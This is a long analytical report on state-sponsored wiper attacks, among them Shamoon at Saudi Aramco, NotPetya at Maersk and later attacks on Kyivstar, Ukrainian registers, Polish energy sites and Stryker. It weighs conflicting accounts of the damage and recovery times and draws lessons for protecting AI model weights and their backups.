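Symantec, an American security company, found that Shamoon first overwrote users' files in folders with names such as "document", "download", "picture" and "desktop", along with Windows configuration files. It replaced their contents with fragments of an image of a burning American flag. It then overwrote the disk's startup record and active partition. In *Shamoon/DistTrack Malware* (2012), the US government security teams ICS-CERT and US-CERT judged the overwritten data unrecoverable. Each infected computer also reported to a machine inside Aramco's network how many files it had lost, so the attackers could track the damage.

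Shamoon wiped tens of thousands of computers even though experts thought its code was poor. Jeffrey Carr, who ran the security firm Taia Global, told VOA that the code contained very basic errors and was unlikely to be professional work.

### The claim of responsibility and the case against Iran

On the day of the attack, a previously unknown group called the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility on Pastebin, a website for posting text anonymously. It said it was punishing the Saudi royal family for atrocities in Syria, Bahrain and other countries, and had set out to destroy 30,000 computers. Recorded Future's *Cyber Attacks in the Spin Cycle* notes that another group, the Arab Youth Group, claimed the attack the same day. The Cutting Sword's claim is more credible. eWeek reported that the antivirus entrepreneur Eugene Kaspersky had pointed out that the date and time in its post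 matched those written into Shamoon. The group had also given the figure of 30,000 computers days before Aramco did.

At the end of August someone posted passwords for Aramco's routers and its chief executive's email account. CCDCOE's legal case study treats the post as proof that the attackers still had access to the network, but they could have collected the passwords before the wiper ran.

American intelligence officials blamed Iran but gave no specific evidence, Perlroth noted. The public case was circumstantial. Carr told VOA that Tehran had urged Riyadh in July not to raise oil exports while sanctions limited Iran's own. A wiper had also struck Iran's oil ministry that April, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas* suggests that Shamoon may have been a response to that attack.

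Iran dismissed the accusation as politically motivated, and Saudi officials declined to name any country. *The Shamoon Virus*, an episode of the podcast Malicious Life, notes that the code contained the phrase "Arabian Gulf", while Iranians insist on "Persian Gulf". This is only weak evidence against Iranian involvement, because an attacker could easily have planted the phrase. Iran remains the main suspect, and a later analysis by the Washington Institute lists Shamoon among Iran's retaliatory cyberattacks.

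### Thirty thousand computers or thirty-five thousand

Aramco said on 26 August 2012 that the attack had hit about 30,000 workstations. The Register's *Hack on Saudi Aramco hit 30,000 workstations, oil firm admits* (2012) puts this at three in four of an estimated 40,000, matching Perlroth's figure of three-quarters of the company's PCs. By December the company was saying that more than 30,000 computers had been "compromised or affected", according to Treasury & Risk (2012).

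The higher figure comes from the slides for Kubecka's talk at the Black Hat security conference, *How to Implement IT Security after a Cyber Meltdown* (Kubecka, 2015), which give more than 35,000 PCs and more than half of all Windows systems. If Aramco had only 40,000 workstations, 35,000 would be nearly nine in ten of them, so "more than half" probably refers to a larger total that includes servers or the machines of affiliated companies. *'No emails, no phones, nothing'*, an Arabian Business report on her talk, mentions that Shamoon hit email servers. Both numbers could then be right, with 30,000 counting desktop machines and 35,000 counting all affected machines. But nobody has published an inventory, and the attackers gave the round figure of 30,000 before the company did.

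### Two accounts of the recovery

Aramco described a short interruption. Kubecka, three years later, described a long and expensive one.

| | Aramco in August 2012 | Kubecka in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged computers | Cleaned and returned to service | The company bought 50,000 new hard drives |
| Office network | Main services restored by 26 August | Back online after five months |
| Fuel distribution in Saudi Arabia | Unaffected | Tank trucks turned away for 17 days |
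| Oil production | Unaffected | Unaffected |

In Kubecka's account, email and office phones stopped working. Employees wrote reports on typewriters and faxed contracts one page at a time. Aramco could not take payment from the trucks that came to collect fuel, so it stopped selling to them. After 17 days, it began giving fuel away to keep the country supplied. It also flew staff to factories in Southeast Asia to buy hard drives straight off the production line.

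Aramco did not respond when CNNMoney asked it to confirm this. Kubecka had inside knowledge of the recovery, but Aramco hired her after the attack to secure its offices abroad, so she probably heard about the first days at headquarters from others. Her claim that Aramco's purchase raised hard drive prices for buyers everywhere until January 2013 is hard to believe. Manufacturers were then making more than 500 million drives a year, so the 50,000 that Aramco bought were about an hour's output.

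The purchase itself is credible, because two people close to the investigation told Perlroth in 2012 that Aramco was replacing the drives in tens of thousands of PCs. Technicians can reinstall Windows on a wiped drive, but when there are thousands of PCs to restore, it is quicker to fit new drives with the software already installed. Replacing the drives also preserves the old ones as evidence. A company that did this could fairly say it had returned its workstations to service.

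The two timetables also measure different things. Aramco's eleven days covered its "main internal network services", while Kubecka's five months ended when the company had a newly secured network and a larger security team. Some services were still missing in late August. Gulf News reported that the main website was down after the company had announced the restoration, and Aramco was still restricting remote access. The timing of the outage also helped, because employees returned from the Eid holiday only on 25 August and few of them needed the network for much of the outage.

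The account of the trucks is harder to reconcile with Aramco's statements. Seventeen days after the attack was about 1 September, nearly a week after Aramco's chief executive said that distribution was working as reliably as ever. Perhaps the pumps and depots worked and only the payment system failed, though customers who came for fuel would not have seen much difference.

Two weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate for restoring basic office services, and five months for rebuilding the network to a standard the company trusted. Aramco had unusual advantages in both because it owned a fleet of aircraft and could pay to be served ahead of other customers. Kubecka thought the attack would have bankrupted a smaller company.

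### RasGas and the later waves

On 27 August, twelve days after the attack on Aramco, a virus hit RasGas, a liquefied natural gas producer in neighbouring Qatar. A person familiar with the matter told a Dow Jones reporter (Said, 2012) that the company's technicians had identified it as Shamoon and that some computers were "completely dead". RasGas did not name the virus. It said the attack had affected desktop computers but not production or scheduled cargoes, much as Aramco had said of its own attack.

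RasGas may have recovered faster than Aramco, which needed about ten days to bring back its main services. *RasGas hit by computer virus* (Farrell, 2012) reports that RasGas had restored its email servers by 31 August, although its website was still down. But RasGas did not say how many machines it had lost or when it finished repairing them, so a faster recovery may only mean that it had less to repair.

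Shamoon was used again four years later. Symantec's *Shamoon* describes a largely unchanged version, set to start wiping at 8:45 pm on Thursday 17 November 2016, after most Saudi offices had closed for the weekend. This time the picture was of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian refugee who had drowned the year before. The operators had loaded the wiper with passwords apparently stolen from the target organisations, which probably let it spread through their networks. It is not known how they got the passwords.

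Malware News' *Protecting Against Shamoon 2 and Stonedrill*, a reposted commentary and a weaker source, reports that this wave hit the Saudi civil aviation authority and other government bodies. It adds that an official alert in January 2017 described a further wave whose victims included three government agencies and four private companies. Attackers used Shamoon again in 2018. The later victims published much less about their recoveries than Aramco did, and the public record does not show whether they had learned from its experience. Some of them plainly had not closed the route Shamoon took in 2012, since nearly the same program worked again once its operators had the right passwords.

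### What survived, and how far anyone has checked

According to eWeek, Aramco credited its survival to isolated networks, which it said had protected systems and databases including those for exploration, production, exports, sales, distribution, finance and human resources.

Aramco's claim that the attack did not affect oil production has the best support. CNNMoney saw company records showing that output held steady at 9.5 million barrels a day. Kubecka, who contradicted the company on much else, agreed with it on this, and her slides describe the industrial control systems as isolated from the office network. ICS-CERT and US-CERT found no evidence that Shamoon targeted industrial control equipment. Byres Security (2012), a firm that specialises in protecting such equipment, found no sign that the attack had harmed it, though the firm quoted a journalist who suspected that Aramco was defining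 "oil production" very narrowly.

The evidence for the claim about the databases comes almost entirely from Aramco. No outside investigator has published an examination of the finance, sales or exploration systems, and the story of the unpaid trucks suggests that sales, at least, depended on office computers that Shamoon had wiped. Aramco also did not say in its statements what backups it had or whether the attackers had reached them. The American advisory recommended that other companies copy critical files to a central store, back them up daily and periodically make an offline copy, but it did not describe what Aramco had done.

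It is also unclear whether the attackers ever tried to get into the isolated networks. Saudi officials said that the attackers had aimed to stop the flow of oil and gas, and that firewalls and network segmentation had stopped them. If so, the separation held against a real attempt. But in their own message, the attackers mentioned only destroying office computers, and the wiper's list of folders fits that aim. If they never tried to reach the production network, the attack does not show how strong Aramco's barriers were.

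The Aramco case therefore shows that an attacker can wipe most of an organisation's office computers and cause months of trouble without reaching systems on separate networks or the data that would be hardest to replace. It does not show that the separation would hold against attackers who had studied it and were trying to reach those systems.

How well this carries over to an AI company depends on where it keeps its checkpoints. Researchers start jobs and read results on a training cluster from their laptops all day, so its storage may be exposed to attack more like Aramco's email servers than its oil wells. A copy that no laptop can reach would be better isolated, as the wells were.

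Aramco's exploration data was probably its closest equivalent to model weights, because the surveys were expensive but their results cost almost nothing to copy. Aramco said that the databases holding this data were on an isolated network and survived. Destroying them would have done more lasting damage than wiping office PCs, but there is no public evidence that the attackers looked for them.

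## NotPetya and Maersk, 2017

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya wiper disabled most of the computers at A.P. Moller-Maersk, the Danish company that ships about a fifth of the world's containers. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in Davos the following January that Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs, 4,000 servers and 2,500 applications, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. Saudi Aramco had mainly lost office computers to Shamoon, but Maersk also lost the servers its staff needed to log in, and it found only one usable copy of the records on them.

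Maersk was probably not the intended victim. SecurityWeek's *Maersk Reinstalled 50,000 Computers After NotPetya Attack* reports that American and Ukrainian agencies blamed Russia for the attack, and that Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, thought his company was collateral damage. The Russian hackers were targeting Ukraine, where Maersk had an office.

### A tax program and an administrator's login

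Companies that do business in Ukraine commonly file their tax returns with a program called M.E.Doc. The attackers delivered NotPetya through a backdoor in the program's automatic updates, so a company could be infected just by keeping its tax software current. Adam Banks, Maersk's chief technology and information officer, explained this at a 2019 conference (Computer Weekly, *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*, 2019). Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year after the attack, traced the company's infection to its Odessa office (Dark Reading, *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, 2019).

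Microsoft found that once NotPetya had infected one machine, it searched the internal network for other workstations and for the servers that manage accounts. It could spread by exploiting a flaw in Windows, but Banks said Maersk had already installed the patch for that. NotPetya could also steal login credentials from an infected machine and use them on others, which the patch did not prevent.

Maersk ran M.E.Doc on a server that it was about to move to the cloud. The day before the attack, a domain administrator, whose account controlled the company's Windows machines, logged on to inventory that server and then logged off. This left credentials on the server, which NotPetya used to enter other machines as an administrator. Banks said that NotPetya infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers within seven minutes and stopped when it had almost nothing left to infect. He guessed that Maersk would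 have lost 400 to 500 machines if it had granted administrators' powers only for limited periods.

His server figures are inconsistent, because in the same talk he said NotPetya destroyed about 3,500 of Maersk's 6,200 servers. Powell put the loss at 3,000 and Snabe at 4,000, so the safest estimate is between those two.

Staff at Maersk's operations centre noticed that people in some offices were not logging on and others were suddenly dropping off. Banks checked for public holidays and bad weather, then ordered a shutdown of the whole network, which took six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). If the seven-minute figure is roughly right, the order came too late for most machines. Of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office, eight still worked.

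### Encryption without a working ransom

NotPetya encrypted its victims' computers and displayed a ransom demand, so researchers first took it for ransomware. Within days it turned out to be a wiper, the trade publication Cargo Facts reported.

Victims soon had no way to buy their files back. Cluley's *The inside story of the Maersk NotPetya ransomware attack* includes a podcast from two days after the attack, in which the journalist David Bisson explained that victims had to email proof of payment to a single address and wait for a key. The email provider had closed that mailbox. Bisson also pointed out that checking hundreds or thousands of payments by hand would take a long time. Criminals who expected to make money would probably have built a better system, though the mailbox closure was the provider's decision and is not evidence of what the attackers wanted.

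Banks said in 2025 that Microsoft had broken the encryption, but he rejected decryption as a way to recover the company because technicians would have had to decrypt each device separately. Maersk had tens of thousands of ordinary PCs to restore, so for the company the encryption amounted to destruction. An AI company that had lost its only copy of a model on one such machine would have been willing to spend weeks decrypting it.

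### One hundred and fifty servers that copied one another

Maersk kept its user accounts on about 150 Windows servers called domain controllers. Each had its own copy of the accounts and sent changes to the others, so staff could still log in if one failed. NotPetya corrupted all but one, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*.

The servers were replicas, and a deletion on one replica can spread to the rest, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that this happened at Maersk. NotPetya seems to have attacked each server directly, because all of them ran Windows, were on the same network and accepted the same administrator's credentials. Having many servers protected Maersk against a broken disk or a flooded office, but not against an attack that could reach all of them.

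Maersk's backup directory servers were Windows machines like the primary ones and just as exposed to NotPetya. That is enough to explain their loss, though Powell said that NotPetya's developers had designed it specifically to destroy online backups. Maersk had never thought it possible to lose both sets, Powell said, and for a time believed it had nothing from which to restart the network.

The surviving server was offline because of a power cut, which Banks said in 2025 had lasted 48 hours. The Cipher Brief places the server in Ghana, but the Maersk executives, including Powell in two 2019 talks, place it in Lagos, Nigeria. Banks ran the recovery, so his version deserves more weight, although both accounts would make sense if the disk left Ghana by way of Lagos. According to Banks, the local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet collected him and the drive. Two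 former managers of Maersk's account systems, Gavin Ashton and Bharat Halai, also describe rescuing the sole surviving copy in an episode of the podcast The Ransomware Files.

The Lagos server was offline because of a power cut rather than as a precaution, though Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed* describes its copy as an offline backup. The server would normally have rejoined the network when the power returned. If that had happened shortly before the attack, NotPetya would probably have destroyed that copy too.

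Maersk's luck was less extraordinary than it sounds, because the company had so many servers. If power cuts and breakdowns took each of the 150 offline 1% of the time, and these failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one was offline at any given moment would be about 78%. If each was offline only 0.1% of the time, the chance would be about 14%. For a company with four online copies of an unreleased model, each offline 1% of the time, it would be about 4%.

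It is also unclear how badly Maersk needed the surviving copy. Powell called the situation at one point "an extinction-level event", while Banks estimated that the drive had saved up to four weeks. His estimate implies that Maersk could have rebuilt the directory without the drive, presumably by recreating accounts and permissions from staff records. A developer that lost all its weights would have no such records and would have to train the model again.

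Even after Maersk had the drive, restoring the directory took nine days. Powell thought companies should aim for 24 hours, because they can't repair much else until the directory is back. The directory was tiny compared with the rest of Maersk's data, but the rest was hard to use without it. An AI company would face a similar delay if its checkpoints survived but the system that controls access to them did not.

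### What Maersk restored and what it rebuilt

Maersk recovered its accounts from the Lagos drive. It rebuilt most of its Windows machines with clean software, which Banks believed had saved eight to ten days compared with removing the malware and decrypting the old systems. Sales and support staff learned to set up PCs so that technicians could work on the servers. Maersk planned to send the software to its offices on USB sticks, but shops did not have enough of them. Instead it sent the software over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and the consulting firm Deloitte to those firms' local offices, which copied it onto sticks.

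Deloitte counted more than 60,000 laptop builds, above Snabe's 45,000 PCs and the 49,000 laptops that Banks said NotPetya had destroyed. Maersk upgraded to Windows 10 worldwide during the rebuild, so the higher figure may include machines that NotPetya had not damaged. A rebuilt laptop would have lacked any files its user had kept only on the old disk.

NotPetya did not infect Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes or central storage network, Banks said, so staff could recover central data from intact backups. But they had lost the index they needed to find things in those backups, because it was on an infected server. A developer with years of checkpoints could have the same trouble if attackers wiped its only record of which file belonged to which run.

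According to Maersk's *Q2 2017 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2017), chief executive Søren Skou told investors in August 2017 that the company had lost access to its data but never the data itself. The slides for the same call (Maersk, 2017) made the narrower claim that there was no data breach or "data-loss to third party", which concerns theft rather than destruction. They also reported that "all recoverable applications" were running again, which implies that some were not recoverable.

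Banks later said that NotPetya had destroyed about 1,000 of Maersk's 1,200 applications, and Powell described more than 1,000 as totally unrecoverable. Snabe's figure of 2,500 is hard to reconcile with a total of 1,200, unless he was counting each installation separately. An application consists of a program and its settings, and a company can often reinstall or replace one without losing the records it worked on. Maersk therefore probably kept its main business records but permanently lost many program set-ups and some files on individual computers. The claim that it kept all its data is based on the company's own statements.

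### Ten days or three months

Snabe told the Davos audience that the whole reinstallation took ten days and would normally take six months. Banks told the Infosecurity Europe conference in 2025 that the business was not fully back online for three months. Based on the accounts in the table, both men could be describing the same recovery.

| Time after the attack | What had happened by then | Source |
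|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Maersk had recovered its account directory | Dark Reading |
| 10 days | It had reinstalled its PCs, servers and applications | iTnews |
| 2 weeks | Shipping volumes were back to normal | Maersk |
| 5 weeks | It had rebuilt its core IT | Deloitte |
| 3 months | The whole business was back online | Infosecurity Magazine |

Maersk can hardly have restored everything in Snabe's ten days. It spent nine of them recovering the directory, and many applications would not have worked without it. Deloitte's team, which checked the security of all new server builds, processed just over 1,200 in ten days. If those were the ten days Snabe meant, Maersk still had most of its 4,000 servers to rebuild. He probably meant that the company had enough working computers by then to stop running on manual processes.

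Shipping recovered sooner than the computers because much of the work did not depend on them. Maersk kept control of its vessels throughout. Snabe said that volumes fell by only 20% because staff handled the other 80% by hand, and Powell said the most helpful tool was WhatsApp groups on employees' own phones. Banks said that 95% of containers reached their destinations on time. The 80% and 95% figures are compatible if Maersk turned away some cargo and delivered most of what it had accepted. Port authorities also let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork later. Skou's claim that business was normal after two weeks omits this concession.

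He also told investors that affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days. But Maersk's Los Angeles terminal was closed from 27 June to 1 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). Deloitte took nine days to restart what it called the world's most automated terminal.

The cost estimates also grew over time. In August 2017, Maersk forecast a loss of $200–300 million. Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) narrowed the effect on profit to $250–300 million, about 1% of the year's revenue and almost all of it in the third quarter. In 2019, Banks spoke of $350 million in lost revenue, and in 2025 of $700 million for the attack and recovery, not counting lost revenue. Maersk may have treated some of the spending on new equipment as investment, which would keep it out of the 2017 profit figure, but no published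 breakdown supports the $700 million. The annual report is the better source for the attack's cost in 2017.

Maersk also had a lot of outside help. Banks said 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined his own staff of 2,000. Deloitte puts its team at just over 130, so either IBM supplied nearly all the rest or Banks was counting people in local offices who helped only briefly. He credited this help to Maersk's decision to be open about the attack, which also let him borrow cloud engineers from companies NotPetya had missed. An AI company might find it harder to bring in 10,000 outsiders, because each would need some access to systems it normally hides from spies.

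### Merck, TNT and the total damage

Other victims had longer or less certain recoveries. The attack halted production at one facility of the American drug company Merck and cost it $135 million in third-quarter sales (Mezher, 2017). Merck also had to borrow doses of its Gardasil 9 vaccine from the US government's stockpile. Merck (2017) put the effect of that borrowing on third-quarter sales at about $240 million, though it attributed part of this to higher demand. Merck later reported in its full-year results that the attack had cost it about $125 million more in fourth-quarter sales, for a total of about $260 million. It was still losing sales more than three months after NotPetya struck, even though it could presumably replace its computers as easily as Maersk could.

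FedEx came closest to publicly admitting a permanent loss. In July 2017 it warned that it was "reasonably possible" that its delivery subsidiary TNT would never fully restore its systems or recover all the critical business data that NotPetya had encrypted. TNT was still doing much of its work by hand, and FedEx couldn't say when the recovery would be finished. iTnews later described permanent damage as likely, a stronger claim than FedEx had made. Companies issue such warnings to protect themselves in case the worst happens, so this one doesn't show that TNT lost the data for good.

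SecurityWeek lists the food company Mondelez among the large victims whose reported costs ran from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Those figures do not show how long Mondelez took to recover or whether it lost data. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* puts the damage to all victims at around $10 billion, a figure usually credited to the US government. The paper gives no method for the estimate, so the figure is at best a rough indication of scale. Maersk's $300 million would be about 3% of that total.

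Maersk is the best-documented victim partly because it chose to discuss the attack publicly. Powell said NotPetya hit two very large American companies harder than Maersk, but he declined to name them. Companies that recovered badly have more reason to keep quiet, so Maersk's recovery may have been better than most.

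## Other destructive state attacks, 2013 to 2026

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, few cases of a state remotely destroying computer data were publicly known when Shamoon struck Saudi Aramco in 2012. Many have followed. In 2013 a wiper hit South Korean banks and broadcasters, and in 2014 another hit Sony Pictures. The South Korean and American governments blamed North Korea. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Sandworm, the Russian military unit behind NotPetya, over operations that included attacks on the 2018 Winter Olympics, according to The Insider's *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion*.

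The attacks since December 2023 are the most useful for judging whether a state could delete a trained model. Some of the victims kept their data on virtual servers (computers simulated in software) and managed them through central accounts, much as AI companies do. In two cases, hackers also claimed to have destroyed the backups. In the table, "claimed" marks details reported only by the hackers.

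| Date | Suspected state | Target | What the attackers destroyed | Backups attacked? | Time to restore service | Data lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2023 | Russia | Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile operator | Most of its virtual servers and thousands of PCs | Claimed | 8 days | None disclosed |
| 19 December 2024 | Russia | Ukraine's state registers | Main databases (claimed) | Claimed, in Poland | 16 to 32 days | None, according to the government |
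| 17 September 2025 | Russia | A Ukrainian grain logistics company | Company data | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| 29 December 2025 | Russia | At least 30 Polish wind and solar farms | Software and settings of control equipment | Not known | Not known | Some event logs |
| 29 December 2025 | Russia | A Polish heat and power plant | Files on some computers and parts of server disks | Not known | No outage reported | Not known |
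| 29 December 2025 | Russia | A Polish manufacturer | Files on Windows computers | Backup files on the target list | Not known | Not known |
| 11 March 2026 | Iran | Stryker, an American medical technology company | Contents of tens of thousands of staff devices | Not known | Up to 30 days | Not known |

### Kyivstar, December 2023

Kyivstar is Ukraine's largest mobile operator, with about 24 million subscribers. At about 5 a.m. on 12 December 2023, hackers attacked its core network, the central systems that connect calls and data. They had probably first taken over one employee's account, then administrators' accounts, and then Active Directory, the company's central identity system. In The Record's *CEO of Ukraine's largest telecom operator describes Russian cyberattack*, chief executive Oleksandr Komarov said that control of Active Directory let them do whatever they wanted.

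In December 2023 Komarov said the attack had destroyed about 40% of the company's infrastructure. The following May he told Interfax-Ukraine that it had damaged 4,800 of 5,000 virtual servers and destroyed 70% of the virtual network (*Cyberattack in late 2023 destructs 70% of Kyivstar's virtual infrastructure*, 2024). These figures may be compatible, since the first probably also covers equipment such as radio masts, and a damaged server can sometimes be repaired. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cyber security at the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), told Reuters that the attack had wiped "almost everything", including thousands of virtual servers and PCs (interview carried by Insurance Journal, 2024).

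A group called Solntsepek claimed responsibility. It presented itself as a group of hacktivists, or politically motivated volunteers, but the SBU regards it as a front for Russian military intelligence. According to The Kyiv Independent, the group said it had destroyed 10,000 computers, more than 4,000 servers and all of Kyivstar's cloud storage and backup systems. The server figure was close to the truth, and Komarov's later count was higher. The claim about the backups was at least partly false. Interfax-Ukraine's *Cyber attack destroys about 40% of Kyivstar's infrastructure* quotes Komarov as saying that the attackers erased a database of internal profiles that the network needed, and that staff restored the databases from the company's daily backups.

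Kyivstar does not seem to have said where it kept those backups or whether the attackers tried to delete them. If Komarov was right about how much control the intruders had, either the company's ordinary administrators could not reach the surviving backups or the intruders did not look for them.

A second part of the attack failed. According to Komarov, the attackers also tried to damage physical equipment, including nearly 100,000 base transceiver stations, the units that link phones to the network. Technicians would have had to repair each one by hand, which would have taken months. He said this part failed because staff quickly disconnected the equipment, the two parts of the attack interfered with each other, and the attackers had not allowed for the variety of manufacturers that supplied the equipment.

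Komarov said in May 2024 that the physical network was spread across the country but the virtual network was not spread out in the same way. He also said that segmentation, the division of a network into zones with separate controls, had worked well, though three months earlier he had called the company's systems too centralised. Segmentation may have protected some zones, but it did not save many of the virtual servers.

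In this respect, the virtual servers were like copies of a model managed by a single release system, and the masts were like copies in two separately run clouds.

Kyivstar's parent company, VEON (2023), reported that voice service began to return at 6 p.m. on 13 December. This was about 37 hours after the attack began. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Kyivstar had fully restored service by 20 December. Komarov said a thousand people had worked on the recovery. VEON did not expect the cost of the technical work to be material to its 2023 results, but it estimated that compensating customers would reduce revenue by $95 million, as Kyiv Post reported.

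The attackers kept trying while the company recovered. Vitiuk said in the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU helps repel new russian cyber attacks on Kyivstar* that they had hoped to prolong the outage with a series of strikes. Repeated strikes are especially dangerous for an owner with only one offline backup, because staff have to connect it to restore from it, and an intruder still in the network could then destroy it. A cautious owner would first copy the backup on an isolated machine and restore from the copy.

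### Ukraine's state registers, December 2024

Ukraine's justice ministry manages about 60 state databases, which record births, marriages, companies, court decisions and property. On 19 December 2024 an attack forced it to suspend access to them. The SBU linked the attack to Russian military intelligence and said the hackers had probably spent several months preparing it.

The 2024 attack on Ukraine's state registers is the clearest publicly known case of hackers claiming to have deleted backups in another country. A pro-Russian group called XakNet said it had entered through the state enterprise that runs the registers, stolen a large volume of data, and deleted both the main databases and backup copies on servers in Poland. Olha Stefanishyna, the deputy prime minister and justice minister, confirmed that Ukraine kept the data in several places. She said the attack could have affected servers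 in other countries but refused to elaborate (The Record, *Ukraine's state registers hit with one of Russia's largest cyberattacks, officials say*, 2024). The claim is unconfirmed, though she did not reject it.

On 23 December the first deputy minister, Mykola Kucheriavenko, said backups of all the registers had survived and no information was lost, according to Komersant's *Ministry of Justice of Ukraine restores damaged state registers* (2024). Ukrainian officials do not appear to have said which backups these were. XakNet may have lied about deleting the copies in Poland, or it may have deleted them and missed others. If it missed others, an extra copy stored elsewhere saved the registers, but the public evidence doesn't show which happened.

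Kucheriavenko said that staff would validate the backups before restoring anything. When intruders have been in a network for months, its owner has reason to check that the backups are complete and unaltered.

Stefanishyna expected the most important registers to be back in about two weeks, but restoring them took longer. Online registration of births and marriages resumed on 4 January, after 16 days, and the company register on 9 January, according to Ukrinform's *Justice Ministry finalizing recovery of databases after Russian cyberattack*. The property register was among those that returned only on 20 January, after 32 days. Until then, most real estate sales and long leases were on hold, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine*. During the outage, officials recorded births and deaths on paper, and staff later had to add the records from that period to the restored registers.

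The government's statement that it lost nothing is more credible than a private company's would be, because notaries, businesses and homeowners use the registers constantly and many would have complained if their records had disappeared. A smaller loss, such as entries made in the hours between the last backup and the attack, would be harder to spot.

Even with intact backups, Kyivstar needed eight days to return to full service and the justice ministry needed a month.

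### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a large heat and power plant and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, investigated, and its *Energy Sector Incident Report* compares the attacks to arson because the attackers sought only to destroy.

At the farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that let the grid operator monitor and steer each site remotely. Many of the devices still had factory passwords. The farms kept generating electricity, but their operators lost contact with them. The attackers destroyed mostly software and settings, which a manufacturer or engineer can supply again. They also reset the firewalls, so investigators could not recover complete logs from any of them and had only partial evidence of how the attackers got in.

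The heat and power plant supplies nearly half a million people. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers wanted to irreversibly destroy the data on the plant's internal network. They had taken over privileged accounts in Active Directory, which they used to send a wiper, DynoWiper, to the plant's computers. The plant's security software, which uses decoy files to detect tampering, stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines where it was already running. The attackers tried a slightly altered version the same day and failed again. They also overwrote parts of the disks on at least one server.

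RAND reported that many experts doubt the value of decoys against thieves. At the Polish plant, decoys limited the damage from a wiper, but only after it had started to run.

DynoWiper damages a smaller share of a large file than of a small one. It writes 16-byte random sequences at no more than 4,096 places in a file, so it overwrites at most about 66 kilobytes per file. For the two-terabyte model described earlier, stored as 400 files, that is about 26 megabytes, or 0.0013% of the weights. But the wiper then deletes the files, so engineers would first have to recover them from the disks.

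The attackers used a different program, LazyWiper, on the manufacturer. It overwrites about two-thirds of each file it targets, which would ruin a model. It targets several types of backup file, so it could have destroyed backups kept on the same machines as the originals. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote the overwriting function. The function was apparently meant to be faster than overwriting whole files, but it was much slower.

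Poland did not publicly describe a fourth target until August 2026. Intruders shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a smaller heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 people. They got in through a private mobile network that the local grid operator uses to reach remote equipment, according to The Hacker News (2026). Staff began restoring the plant at about 7:30 that morning, while the intruders were still in the network, and customers did not lose heat or power.

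Investigators have disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible. CERT Polska found that the infrastructure behind the attacks largely matched that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The Record reports that in July 2026 the main attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service, while CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* names Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence group.

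### Stryker, March 2026

The intruders at Stryker erased staff laptops and phones with an ordinary device-management command. Handala, a self-described hacktivist group that security reporters describe as backed by Iran, claimed responsibility. When Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) appeared on the day of the attack, neither the company nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed an Iranian role.

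Handala claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices (Whooley 2026). Press estimates were about 80,000. The group also claimed to have copied 50 terabytes of data before wiping the devices, but investigators found no sign of copying, according to Paubox.

The attack stopped Stryker from taking orders electronically and disrupted manufacturing and shipping. By 10 April, 30 days after the attack, the company had told regulators that it had fully restored its operations. It also reported a material effect on its first-quarter earnings, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Any files that employees kept only on a wiped laptop are probably gone, but Stryker's central systems evidently held enough data for the business to resume.

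This kind of attack on an AI company would probably not erase the model weights, because the service that manages laptops does not normally manage a training cluster's storage. It could still lock researchers out of the cluster for days.

### How long the attackers were inside

Several of these attacks began months before they caused damage. Hackers had tried to get into Kyivstar by March 2023, were inside by May, and probably had full access by November, a few weeks before the attack. At the large Polish plant, investigators found suspicious activity from March 2025 and the theft of the whole account database in July, five months before the wiper ran. They could not prove that the same group was responsible throughout.

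The attack on the Ukrainian grain company was quicker, taking 63 days from the first intrusion on 16 July 2025 to the wiping on 17 September, according to The Insider's report on the findings of the security company ESET. A group called UAC-0099 broke in by phishing and handed its access to Sandworm, which destroyed the data. Yegor Aushev, who runs a Ukrainian security company, told Kyiv Post that hackers usually prepare a large operation for at least three to six months.

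The grain company case suggests that a wiper team can save time by taking over access that spies or another group already have. This could let a state sabotage a training run when it would otherwise be too late. AI companies are obvious targets for spies, so some of this access may be in place before anyone decides to sabotage a run.

### No confirmed case of total loss

There seems to be no confirmed case in which a state destroyed every copy of a dataset that its owner valued and had backed up. Hackers claimed to have destroyed the backups at Kyivstar and at least some of those for Ukraine's registers, but both owners restored their data. The closest thing to an admission of permanent loss came in 2017, when FedEx warned that its subsidiary TNT might never recover all its critical data. Criminals and accidents have destroyed backups along with originals, so the lack of a state example does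 not mean that destroying every copy is technically impossible.

Two failures, if both were real attempts, are weak evidence, because two attempts that each had a 50% chance of success would both fail a quarter of the time.

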